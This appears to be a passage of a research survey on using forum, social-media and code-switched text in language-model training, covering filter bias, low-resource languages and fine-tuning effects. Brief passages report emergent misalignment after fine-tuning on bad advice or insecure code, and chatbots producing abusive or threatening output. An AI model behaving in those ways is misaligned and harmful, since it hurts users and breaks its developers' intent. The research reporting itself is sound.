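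Timing can matter within pretraining too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Some started on safe text only, and later also got Maini and colleagues' refusal dialogues and rewritten web pages, which explain why the harmful content is dangerous. With ordinary text generation, the base models that got this material after 20 or 60 per cent of training were the safest, and those trained only on safe text were the least safe. When the researchers also used the tags for unsafe text to steer the output, introducing the material from the start worked best.

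Models that started earlier also saw more of the rewritten text, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of timing. But safety did not rise steadily with the amount of rewritten text, so amount alone can't explain the results. The experiment did not use raw forum posts, and its results support putting harmful material in context more than leaving it unchanged.

### Adding a low-resource language

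Developers usually add a low-resource language by continued pretraining, because the language has too little text to train a new model. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added 20 African languages to existing models for *AfriqueLLM*, using about 26 billion tokens. They had only 92 million tokens of Tswana and 258 million of Yoruba, so they repeated this text about four times. Such a project starts from a trained model, as Xing and colleagues did, and makes repeated passes over small corpora, as in Mohri and colleagues' experiments.

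Forgetting is a real risk but seems manageable. When Yu and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on web text alone, its translation score for African languages rose from 52.5 to 65.8, while its mathematics score fell from 24.1 to 23.8 and its score on knowledge questions fell from 48.2 to 46.7. Adding computer code, mathematics and machine-translated text raised the mathematics score to 30.9 and the knowledge score to 48.5.

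Developers also limit forgetting through replay, which means mixing in text similar to the original training data. Yu and colleagues included about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. *EstLLM* (2026) reports adding Estonian to Llama 3.1 with a mix of Estonian, English, code, mathematics and instructions. A moderate amount of replay worked best in *EvoLM* (2025), where a model trained on 50 billion further tokens did better when 8 billion of them came from its earlier training data than when 1.6 or 16 billion did.

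Yu and colleagues also started from base models rather than chat models. Much of the safety loss in the tweet experiment came from training a chat model on raw text. A developer who adds the language before post-training avoids overwriting the model's refusals, although the new text may still affect how well the model learns to refuse. Li and colleagues used this order. They mixed 4chan posts into pretraining and found that toxicity was easier to remove later.

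A forum's share of the training text depends on whether one counts only the text in its language or the whole training mix. Suppose a developer adds 40 million tokens of forum posts to the 92 million tokens of Tswana. The posts then make up 30 per cent of the Tswana text. With four passes they come to 160 million tokens, about 0.6 per cent of the whole mix. Their share of the whole mix probably matters more for the model's general reasoning, while their share of the Tswana text matters more for how it writes Tswana. Xing and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effects of the two shares, since all their text was in English.

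Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that filtering helps least when text is scarce and the model is large. A corpus the size of Tswana's is smaller than any they tested, and the smaller the corpus, the sooner unfiltered text gave better results. Their English filter also removed almost three quarters of the sample, much of it presumably in other languages, yet large models predicted English better when trained with those pages included. A few mislabelled pages in a Tswana corpus may therefore do less harm than one would expect. But their models learned only from the small corpus, while an existing model has already learned grammar, facts and reasoning from other languages. Each extra Tswana page could help such a model less, or more if the page contains words and phrases that were not in the model's earlier training data.

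### Fine-tuning on forum answers and private chats

Fine-tuning examples show a model how to respond, so a few can change its behaviour considerably. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of comparisons.

Three quarters of these examples came from websites where users write the text: 400 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a subreddit for short fiction. On Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues took top answers with a score of at least 10 and used software to drop those that were very short, very long or written in the first person. On Reddit, they chose examples by hand because the most upvoted replies are often jokes or trolling. They used questions from the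 general subreddit r/AskReddit only to test the model, since the top answers there were unreliable.

To measure the effect of this selection, the team fine-tuned two smaller models on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples each, one with the filters and one without. Another language model rated the helpfulness of their answers from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered examples scored half a point higher. Both sets came from the same site, so the gain was entirely due to which posts were chosen.

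In January 2021, users complained that Iruda, a Korean chatbot that played a 20-year-old student, made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, its developer, ScatterLab, had trained it on 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had sent on the messaging app KakaoTalk. Iruda selected each reply from a database of 100 million real messages by women in their twenties, rather than composing its own, so an abusive reply could be a message that someone had sent to a friend. Although people often cite the case as a warning about training data, filtering the database might have prevented such replies without any retraining.

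The messages were also private, unlike forum posts. South Korea's privacy regulator fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of data protection law. The regulator found that a clause about "new service development" in the terms of two other apps was not consent. Users also brought a class action. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a judgment by a Seoul court on 12 June 2025, which is under appeal.

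More recently, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (*The Moltbook Files*, 2026) fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-14B on 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a platform like Reddit on which AI agents write the posts. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies of the model on an equal amount of Reddit text. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common misconceptions, the original model chose the correct answer 36.6 per cent of the time. The Reddit versions scored about 21 per cent at all three strengths of training, and the Moltbook versions scored between 19 and 23 per cent.

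Another language model also rated how well the models' answers matched human values. The original scored 93.1 out of 100, and the Reddit versions scored 92.5, 75.0 and 86.9, from the weakest training to the strongest. These ratings show no clear trend, since the lowest score is in the middle, with wide variation around it. The drop in truthfulness is much clearer, but it may not be specific to forums. Brach and colleagues did not test a version fine-tuned on news or encyclopedia articles, and in Xing and colleagues' experiment, even training on C4 made a chat model worse.

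Ordinary instruction data can also cause harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini produced a death threat and a sexual insult after fine-tuning on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers. The original model showed no such behaviour. Developers therefore need to test a fine-tuned model for abusive output even if they used no forum text.

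Some damage from fine-tuning is easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that behaved badly on many subjects after fine-tuning on bad advice about one, such as car maintenance. Human-written data had this broad effect only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. When training on insecure code had misaligned a model, training it on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the problem. Lost reasoning ability seems harder to restore, since 50,000 examples did little to help the Llama model trained on tweets.

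Forum text can also pass on its political slant during fine-tuning, sometimes by design. In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on comments and replies from political subreddits to imitate each community's style and views. Leaving the same subreddits out of pretraining would not prevent this. *Alignment Pretraining* similarly found that fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice misaligned all four models, including the one pretrained on a filtered corpus. A developer who excludes forums from the pretraining corpus therefore still has to check every source of fine-tuning examples.

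## Whose language do the filters remove, and is code-switching a defect?

The case for leaving out whole platforms assumes that nobody can reliably identify individual bad posts. A filter can fail by letting abuse through or by deleting harmless text, and the wrongful deletions do more damage when they repeatedly affect the same groups of people.

### Text that filters flag and readers would keep

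*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl, many of which mention people's gender or origin. Two are word lists: Hatebase, which contains mainly racist and misogynist terms, and the Shutterstock list of sexual vocabulary, which C4's developers used. The other two are classifiers: Dolma's toxicity filter and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from subreddits that Reddit had banned for abuse. The paper also tests three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers while people use it.

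Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which to remove, considering the harm of both keeping and deleting each one. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence described how doctors examine the inside of a wart. Only Dolma's filter had flagged it, and one student wanted to keep it because people with warts could use the information.

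If that rate held for a whole corpus, readers would keep 885 of every 1,000 sentences a filter removed. The true number is probably lower, because the team chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students gave the same answer for 85 per cent of the sentences, but this agreement is weaker than it seems, because two people who each said "keep" at random five times in six would agree on 72 per cent. Stranisci and colleagues treat the exercise as a first pass, since two readers can't represent the range of opinion about harm.

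The filters also seem to have missed some hateful text. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrail MD-Judge classed 2,948 as toxic or as harmful portrayals of groups, which three of the four filters should catch. Many of these may not be hateful, because the students disagreed with most guardrail verdicts. If they had agreed with these verdicts as rarely as with the others, they would have removed about 260 sentences, or one in a thousand of those the filters hadn't flagged.

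Filters also differ in what they flag. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven of them over samples of Common Crawl, looking only at text that mentions a named person. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, so a developer who switches from one to the other will delete mostly different text.

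### Mentions of women and minorities

The audit's most striking numbers concern particular groups. The table shows the share of sentences flagged by three of the filters and by Llama-Guard, Meta's guardrail.

| Sentences that mention | Shutterstock list | Hatebase | Dolma's classifier | Llama-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
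| Central Americans | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters and guardrails erase marginalised groups, but these percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the Shutterstock list flags 10 in each. If the other filters flag 10 more about one group and 3 more about the other, the list's rates are 50 per cent (10 of 20) and 77 per cent (10 of 13), although it removes 1 per cent of the sentences about each group. The table therefore shows which filter is responsible for the deletions, but not how much more often sentences about transgender people are removed.

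Among the filters, only the Shutterstock list has a higher rate for transgender people and Central Americans. A rate of 99.3 per cent suggests that most of the Central American sentences contain the same few sexual words. These sentences may come largely from pornography sites or escort adverts, though the percentages alone can't confirm this.

Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples give a better idea of how much the filters remove, because they include all mentions of named people, flagged or not. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. The figures were 0.9 and 0.3 per cent for Dolma's classifier, and 0.13 and 0.11 per cent for Perspective. Each tool removed a larger share of the mentions of women, but even the Shutterstock list would lower women's share of all mentions only from 21.5 to 21.2 per cent. Before filtering,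 the web pages already mentioned men almost four times as often as women.

Part of this gap comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Many developers would gladly remove such pages, but a list that matches single words can't separate them from other writing about sex. Earlier research that Stranisci and colleagues cite found that such lists also remove text by sex educators and by gay and transgender people.

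### African American Language

Filters remove a much larger share of some dialects than of others. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 mostly English corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. In every corpus, fewer than one document in 500 contained it. In FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, fewer than one in 100,000 did.

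C4 exists both with and without its blocklist, so comparing the two versions shows the effect of that one filter. The version without the blocklist has about 395 million documents, and a classifier labelled 447,032 of them as African American Language. The blocklist removed 37 per cent of these, compared with about 8 per cent of all documents.

Losing some of that 37 per cent does little harm. When three native speakers checked samples of the labelled documents, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The blocklist also missed much of what it should have removed. The speakers judged 28.9 per cent of the remaining dialect texts inappropriate for a model to write, although they seldom agreed on which ones. Many of these texts contained words from the blocklist with a changed spelling or an asterisk in place of a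 letter.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters on equal numbers of web documents in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the documents in African American Language. Length may account for part of the difference, because those documents were about a third shorter on average. Oddly, two of the three exceptions were filters that use Wikipedia as their model of good text.

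Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, had already traced such errors to the labelled comments from which toxicity classifiers learn. Many annotators don't know the dialect and mistake it for rudeness. Much online abuse is also directed at minorities, so a classifier learns to associate words such as "gay" and "Muslim" with abuse. The team made GPT-2 less toxic in four ways, by fine-tuning it on harmless comments or by steering or filtering its output. One steering method raised the model's perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities. Before steering, perplexity on African American tweets was about three times that on white-aligned ones. With another steering method at its strongest setting, it was 385 times as high.

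Xu and colleagues did not filter a pretraining corpus, but Welbl and colleagues' strictest corpus filter had a similar effect.

These errors are a reason to distrust filters, but not to drop platforms instead. Leaving out social media removes every post in the dialect, including those a biased filter would have kept. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects the dialect's share more than filters do. Most of their filters favored transcripts of natural conversation over song lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are rare online.

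### Quality filters and casual writing

What a quality filter keeps depends on the examples its developers chose. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter learned to tell random web pages apart from books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers.

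Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. The score rose by one point for every 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a degree, and all the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14 per cent of the variation in scores.

Style and length made a bigger difference. Among opinion pieces, those that used words like "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and each doubling of length added 9 points. If forum posts follow the same pattern, a 100-word post will score about 27 points lower than an 800-word article, regardless of topic. The filter scored articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets about equally, so it did not help select accurate text.

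Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, used social-media posts as examples of bad text. The team, from two companies and Korea University, built its filter for English web pages out of two small language models. They trained one on academic papers and textbook-like writing, and the other on a million tweets and about 776,000 spam messages. A page's score is

0.7 × z_good − 0.3 × z_bad,

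where z_good and z_bad are its perplexities under the two models, rescaled so that the average page has a value of 0 and one standard deviation equals 1. Pages with low scores stay in the corpus. Suppose two pages are equally unlike a textbook, with a z_good of 0.5. If one of them is also unlike a tweet, with a z_bad of 1, it scores 0.05. If the other resembles a tweet, with a z_bad of −1, it scores 0.65 and is more likely to go.

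The filter removed casino adverts, but it also removed a cheerful anecdote about a girl who tells "Pop" that she can manage without him. Kim and colleagues tested the filter by how many pages it kept that another model had rated as educational. It did slightly worse on this test when they added hate speech to its examples of bad text, so its success came from recognising spam and casual writing, not abuse. Some of the tweets came from collections called "Trump tweets" and "Elon tweets", which are not very typical of social media. The team did not train a language model on the filtered pages, so it's unclear whether removing casual writing improved the corpus.

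DCLM's developers made nearly the opposite choice. According to Deas and colleagues, DCLM's developers trained their filter on two datasets, one of which was ELI5, named after the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users answer questions in simple words. This may be one reason the filter raised the share of comment sections and forums in Wettig and colleagues' sample. One developer could therefore use a popular Reddit explanation as an example of good writing, while another might delete it.

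Quality filters are also a poor way to remove abuse. A filter that Stranisci and Hardmeier built using Wikipedia as its reference kept 85 per cent of all sentences and at least 90 per cent of those that other tools had flagged as toxic. A filter based on OpenWebText kept 55 per cent of all sentences and 69 per cent of the toxic ones, which increased the toxic share of the text by about a quarter. These results make it more plausible that quality filters raised toxic output in Longpre and colleagues' models.

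### A bilingual post and a 0.9 threshold

Some of the filters that scored African American Language lower were language filters, designed only to recognise English. Such filters tend to assign lower confidence to non-standard English, as they do to text that mixes languages.

*KidLM* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2024) describes an English corpus of about 50 million words from 21 sources of children's reading. Nayeem and Rafiei removed sentences in other languages and, to catch those that mix languages, kept only sentences that the software labelled as English with a confidence of at least 0.9. This probably removed little text, because most of the sources were edited news and reference sites for English-speaking children. The same rule would remove far more from a forum where people switch languages all the time.

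Suppose someone in Nairobi posts "Kesho tuna meeting saa tatu, please don't be late" ("Tomorrow we have a meeting at nine, please don't be late"). Language-identification software compares the words and short sequences of letters with the text it was trained on. "Kesho", "saa" and "tatu" point to Swahili, and "meeting", "please" and "late" to English. "Tuna" points to both, because it means "we have" in Swahili and is a fish in English. The software turns this evidence into scores that add up to 1, for example 0.55 for English, 0.40 for Swahili and 0.05 for all other languages.

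A developer collecting Swahili drops the post because it is labelled English, and one collecting English drops it because its score of 0.55 is below the 0.9 threshold. More accurate software would not help, because the scores for all languages add up to 1, so a post correctly scored as half Swahili and half English cannot reach 0.9 in either. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would admit the post to the English corpus but not to the Swahili one.

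A post that changes language between sentences loses only part of its text if the software filters sentence by sentence. If the post is "Nimechelewa. The bus broke down.", an English corpus keeps the second sentence and loses the first, which is Swahili for "I'm late".

Vietnamese has many words like "tuna". *VietMix* (Tran, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "ban", an English word that can also be Vietnamese for "friend", "table" or "sell" if the writer leaves out the accents, as many people do online. Software that looks at one word at a time can't tell which is meant. Tran and colleagues had three large language models read each post in full and vote on its language, which works for ten thousand posts but would be expensive for billions.

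### Urdu in Latin letters

Filters can remove text in a non-standard script even if it contains only one language. Urdu is normally written in a form of the Arabic script, but many people type it in Latin letters. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with QLoRA for Offensive Language Detection* (Hussain, Qasim and colleagues, 2025) describes this Roman Urdu, often mixed with English, as a dominant form of online writing in Pakistan and parts of India. Roman Urdu has no standard spelling, so the word for "not" may appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi".

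If language-identification software was trained on Urdu only in Arabic script, the message "yaar kal nahi aa sakta" ("mate, I can't come tomorrow") shares no letters with its Urdu training data. The software still has to divide its scores among the languages it has labels for, and may give 0.35 to Indonesian and the rest to a dozen others. A threshold of 0.9 would then exclude the message, while a threshold of 0.3 would put it in the Indonesian corpus.

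A label for Roman Urdu would help, but perhaps not if the software also has one for Hindi in Latin letters. Everyday Hindi and Urdu are so similar that this message could be either. The software might reasonably score each at 0.5, and the message would fail again even though its meaning is hardly in doubt.

Hussain and colleagues tried to detect offensive posts in such text. They collected 46,026 comments, mostly from Facebook, slightly more than half of them offensive. Because the language models they used had been trained on little Roman Urdu, they translated the comments into English with Google Translate before training classifiers on them. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 91 out of 100, a measure that combines the share of offensive comments it found with the share of its flags that were correct. The team acknowledges that this score is for translated text.

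On an ordinary forum, a larger share of the posts the same classifier flags would be harmless, because few posts there are offensive. Suppose it finds 91 per cent of offensive posts and wrongly flags 9 per cent of harmless ones, which would give about the same score on Hussain and colleagues' data. In the imaginary forum with 40 abusive posts among 1,000, it would remove about 36 abusive posts and 86 harmless ones. Seven in ten deletions would be mistakes, so the premise that nobody can reliably pick out the bad posts is largely right here. But the filtered forum would still have 874 harmless posts and only 4 abusive ones, reducing the abusive share from 4 per cent to less than half a per cent. Leaving out the whole forum would remove those 4 abusive posts but also lose the 874 harmless ones.

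### Noise, or how bilinguals write?

Developers who treat mixed text as noise worry that sharing a token such as "tuna" or "ban" between two languages may blur what the model learns about the word in each. The model also learns that English words can follow Swahili ones, so it may write "meeting" instead of the proper word, "mkutano", when someone asks for a formal letter in Swahili. Speakers may also object to this. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English to ones that used African American Language.

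That study also supports keeping the text, because people can want a model to understand mixed language without wanting it to write that way. Deleting mixed posts from the corpus makes a model less likely to do either. A model also trained on plenty of unmixed Swahili should learn that a formal letter that begins in Swahili usually continues in Swahili. Developers can reinforce this in post-training by rewarding answers in the language the user asked for.

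This reply is weaker for languages with little edited text. If a language has 90 million words of edited text and 10 million words of mixed posts, the posts make up a tenth of the corpus. If it has only 5 million words of edited text, they make up two thirds, and the model may see too little of the unmixed language to learn when to stick to it. The worry about unwanted switching is therefore most serious for the languages that most need the posts.

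The case for keeping mixed text is that many bilingual people write this way and will write to a chatbot this way too. Knowing each language separately doesn't seem to be enough, since Tran and colleagues cite research which found that multilingual models did well in each language alone but struggled when people mixed them. Standard translation tests rarely reveal the problem because they consist mostly of formal writing.

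Tran and colleagues collected 10,254 posts that mix Vietnamese and English from Threads, Meta's text-based social network, and had experts translate 1,002 of them to make a test set. They fine-tuned three models on about 8,800 of the rest, paired with machine-made English translations. The table gives translation quality, scored from 0 to 100 by a model called xCOMET.

| Model | Existing version | Fine-tuned on mixed posts | With 81,768 artificial examples added |
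|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 67.0 | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 77.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| GemmaX2 (9 billion) | 77.8 | 80.6 | 81.8 |

Much of Llama's 11-point gain may come from learning to translate Vietnamese at all. The experiment can't rule this out, because it had no control model fine-tuned on unmixed Vietnamese. GemmaX2's gain is better evidence because its developers had already trained it specifically for translation in 28 languages, including Vietnamese. The model still gained almost 3 points from a few thousand posts, far more per example than it gained from the artificial text.

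Fine-tuning on translations can't show what mixed posts do in pretraining, where the model would also learn to write from them. There is some reason to expect mixed posts to help there. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) attributes part of English models' ability in other languages to foreign text that slipped into their corpora. Mohri and colleagues' results with pages that an English filter would remove suggest the same. Mixed sentences might help more than separate foreign pages because they put words from two languages in the same context. A model that reads "tuna meeting saa tatu" in one post and "tuna mkutano saa tatu" in another has a clue that "meeting" and "mkutano" mean the same thing.

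But most of the text in those studies was probably whole pages or passages in another language, and nobody measured unwanted switching. A fair test would pretrain one model on edited Swahili plus mixed posts, and another on the same edited text plus the same posts translated into plain Swahili. It would then measure how well each model understands mixed questions and how often it slips into English when asked for Swahili. If mixed text is noise, the model trained on the translated posts should switch less and understand mixed questions almost as well.

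## What text is left for a low-resource language without these platforms?

Leaving out posts and comments does little harm to a language that has plenty of other text, such as English. Nearly half of all web addresses lead to English pages, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while languages of poorer countries are underrepresented online even when hundreds of millions of people speak them.

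Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but only 0.057 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl are in one of them. This figure comes from Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), an account of a University of Pretoria project to collect text and build models for 40 African languages. Common Crawl's automatic labels cover only 28 African languages, so a developer who selects pages by label will find no pages in the others.

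The Pretoria team combined its own selection from Common Crawl with existing open collections, including FineWeb2 and Wikipedia. It started with 26.6 million documents and removed about 9 million that were too short and a million exact duplicates. This left 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages, about half of them in Afrikaans and Swahili. 173 of the languages have fewer than a million tokens each, roughly the length of one Bible, and 86 have fewer than 10,000, which is shorter than the Gospel of Mark.

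Part of the shortage comes from how the web is crawled. For a crawl in late 2025, 85 contributors in 19 countries suggested 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points. The number of Setswana pages then almost quadrupled, and Luganda pages rose by 160 per cent. The open web therefore has some text that earlier corpora missed, and finding it could partly make up for the loss of forums. But the gain across all African languages was 343,000 pages, from a crawl of 28.75 million pages on 15,561 domains. Presumably most African websites publish mainly in English, French or Arabic.

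### South Africa's official languages

In South Africa, the amount of text left varies widely between languages. Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026), in *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, merged eight public collections into a corpus for the country's eleven official written languages. Afrikaans supplied 65 per cent of the 3.8 billion training tokens and English 19 per cent, although the team took English from only three of the eight collections. The table compares the other languages with Afrikaans, and its last column shows the number of tokens per person who speaks the language at home.

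| Language | Speakers (millions) | Training tokens (millions) | Tokens per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 6.4 | 2,476 | 389 |
| isiZulu | 14.6 | 320 | 22 |
| Sesotho | 4.7 | 98 | 21 |
| isiXhosa | 9.8 | 152 | 16 |
| Setswana | 5.0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Tshivenda | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| siSwati | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Sepedi | 6.0 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Xitsonga | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| isiNdebele | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

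For five of these languages, the corpus has only about one token per speaker, so official status evidently doesn't guarantee much text. One of the eight collections came from a national programme to build language resources, and it supplied fewer than 10 million words for all the languages combined after filtering.

These counts are not upper limits. The AfriqueLLM team had 92 million tokens of Setswana (which it calls Tswana), nine times as many as Lombard and colleagues had. The two teams merged different collections, and filtered and tokenized them differently.

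Lombard and colleagues write that they included no user-generated data. They added no dump from any platform, but several of their collections are filtered versions of Common Crawl, which contains forum pages and comment sections. A corpus with no user-generated text at all would be smaller, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Bibles and broadcasters

In many small languages, the longest text online is a translation of the Bible. *On Language Models for Creoles* reports that the first sizeable dataset of Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole with tens of millions of speakers, came from magazines that a religious society publishes in many languages. *Low-Resource Cross-Lingual Adaptive Training for Nigerian Pidgin* (2023) later used 29,737 Bible verses, or about 750,000 words at roughly 25 words per verse.

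Bible translators write complete sentences and check their spelling, so their text scores well on quality filters. But a model that learns a language from the Bible is trained on many sentences about shepherds and kings and none about buses, bank accounts or phones. The text also gives one religion's view of marriage, sin and unbelievers. Because the same book is translated into hundreds of languages, it contains nothing about the place where people speak the language being learned.

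News covers modern life, but in few African languages. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) lists 11 in which Voice of America publishes and 10 in which the BBC does, 14 in all. Editors at these foreign public broadcasters decide which subjects the text covers. News articles also contain little of what people ask a chatbot for, such as advice, instructions or a polite letter to a landlord.

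But some news is informal. *An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts* (2026) describes a set of 416,343 Nigerian Pidgin entries from sites such as BBC Pidgin and Prime9ja. The entries include local idioms, non-standard grammar and mixed language, which developers elsewhere look for on social media.

Edited sources can also use different written varieties of the same language. According to *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (2024), BBC Pidgin uses a different written variety from the Pidgin Wikipedia, whose contributors consider one of the two online Bibles closer to their own usage. Since the BBC has published far more text than the Wikipedia volunteers, a model trained only on edited sources will probably write like the BBC.

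### Small encyclopedias and official records

The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition is a poor measure of how much text it has. The Egyptian Arabic edition had over 1.6 million pages in September 2024 but only about 80 million words, or 50 words per page, according to Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2025) in *Nile-Chat*. When they chose pages for translation exercises, they had to remove empty ones and excess articles on astronomy. So many short pages on one subject suggest that software produced them by filling a template with entries from a database. Such pages would give a model many star names to learn from but few distinct sentences.

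The Cantonese edition has a similar problem on a smaller scale. For *Developing and Utilizing a Large-Scale Cantonese Dataset for Multi-Tasking*, Jiang, Truong and colleagues (2025) extracted text from 137,342 pages. Half of these had 91 characters or fewer, about two or three sentences. After filtering, the whole encyclopedia came to 7 million tokens.

Official records can be a much larger source where the state does its business in the language, as with the Dutch council documents in GPT-NL. Parliamentary debates are especially useful because they are transcribed speech, with questions, interruptions and arguments. But the speakers are politicians, and they discuss politics and administration. Official records hardly exist in languages such as Chichewa, whose speakers deal with a state that writes in English.

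### Translated, generated and mislabelled text

Machine translation can cheaply produce text in a language that has little, but Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) warns that the result may lack linguistic precision and cultural understanding. Errors can also survive several rounds of correction, as happened with a Luxembourgish dataset. One team had used Google Translate on a set of English sentence pairs that test whether one sentence follows from another. Plum, Körner and colleagues (2026), in *ltzGLUE*, found many grammar and vocabulary mistakes in the translations and had a ChatGPT model improve them. After a second model judged the quality, they discarded nearly a quarter of the set. Nearly 10 per cent of the labels were also wrong, often because the ChatGPT model had "corrected" sentences that were deliberately false.

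They found these errors because the set was small and they were checking it for a test. Nobody checks a web page this way before it enters a corpus. If a shop's website has a machine-translated Luxembourgish version, language-identification software will label it Luxembourgish and most filters will keep it, since it has full sentences and no insults.

Generated text can be narrow in ways that a word count doesn't show. To get Cantonese text about Hong Kong news, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, had a language model comment on groups of articles in the voices of invented people. They got 28,478 comments, but 65 per cent of the invented people were restorers of something old, from ceramics and textiles to old dreams and old time. Another 15 per cent had jobs to do with coffee. Cheng and colleagues still found the comments useful because they contained colloquial Cantonese,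 but a forum would have supplied a wider range of people.

Wrong labels can make the count of a language's text too high or too low. The lab Data Science for Social Impact describes a Hausa page labelled as Arabic and a Chichewa forum post labelled as English, which people collecting Hausa or Chichewa text would miss. To measure the problem, the lab helped build CommonLID, a test of 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages and dialects, with each line labelled by a speaker of the language. The largest general-purpose AI models scored about 24 points lower out of 100 than tools made for identifying languages.

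The opposite error makes a language seem to have more text than it does. The Pretoria team kept a page only if two identification tools agreed on its language, and 109,062 of the 892,000 shortlisted pages passed. Some of the rejected pages were probably in an African language that one tool mistook for a related one. But a developer who accepted the whole shortlist would have had about eight times as many pages, many of them in the wrong language.

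Filtering can remove a lot of text for reasons other than poor quality, though. Lombard and colleagues kept only 3.5 per cent of the words from ParaCrawl, a collection that matches web pages with their translations. They warn that the collection is noisy, but the part they used also covers African languages from outside South Africa, so some of what they dropped may have been good Swahili or Hausa.

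### Cantonese

About 85 million people speak Cantonese, more than speak Italian. But in formal contexts they mostly use written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin and differs from spoken Cantonese in vocabulary and grammar. Cheng and colleagues report that virtually all Hong Kong news articles are in written Chinese, and that many people have long looked down on written Cantonese as vulgar. So news, which supplies much of the edited text in other languages, supplies very little in Cantonese.

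Three teams that collected Cantonese text ended up with very different mixtures. *Unsupervised Mandarin-Cantonese Machine Translation* (2023) describes the work of the earliest team, which was building a system to translate between the two languages.

| Corpus | Share from social media, forums and review sites | Share from encyclopedias |
|---|---|---|
| Translation corpus, 2023 (lines) | 28% | 70% |
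| Jiang and colleagues, 2025 (tokens) | 49% | 0.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2026 (tokens) | 2.5% | 12.5% |

The differences come mostly from what each team set out to collect. The first team used the Cantonese Wikipedia because it was easy to download, and added Instagram posts and comments and some restaurant reviews. Jiang and colleagues wanted text close to speech, so they wrote software to copy discussions from LIHKG, a popular Hong Kong forum, and reviews from the restaurant site OpenRice. Cheng and colleagues filled almost half of their corpus with written Chinese from the web and machine-generated English text, because they also wanted the model to know about Hong Kong and not forget what it had already learned. Any estimate of how much of a language's text is on platforms, whether half or a fortieth, therefore depends partly on what the collector chose to gather.

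Jiang and colleagues had 320 million tokens from LIHKG and 350 million from OpenRice. They also had 270 million from Common Crawl, 23 million from the now-defunct newspaper *Apple Daily* and 7 million from Wikipedia. The remaining 403 million came from a Hugging Face collection of sentences whose origin is unclear, though Jiang and colleagues think educational materials are a likely source.

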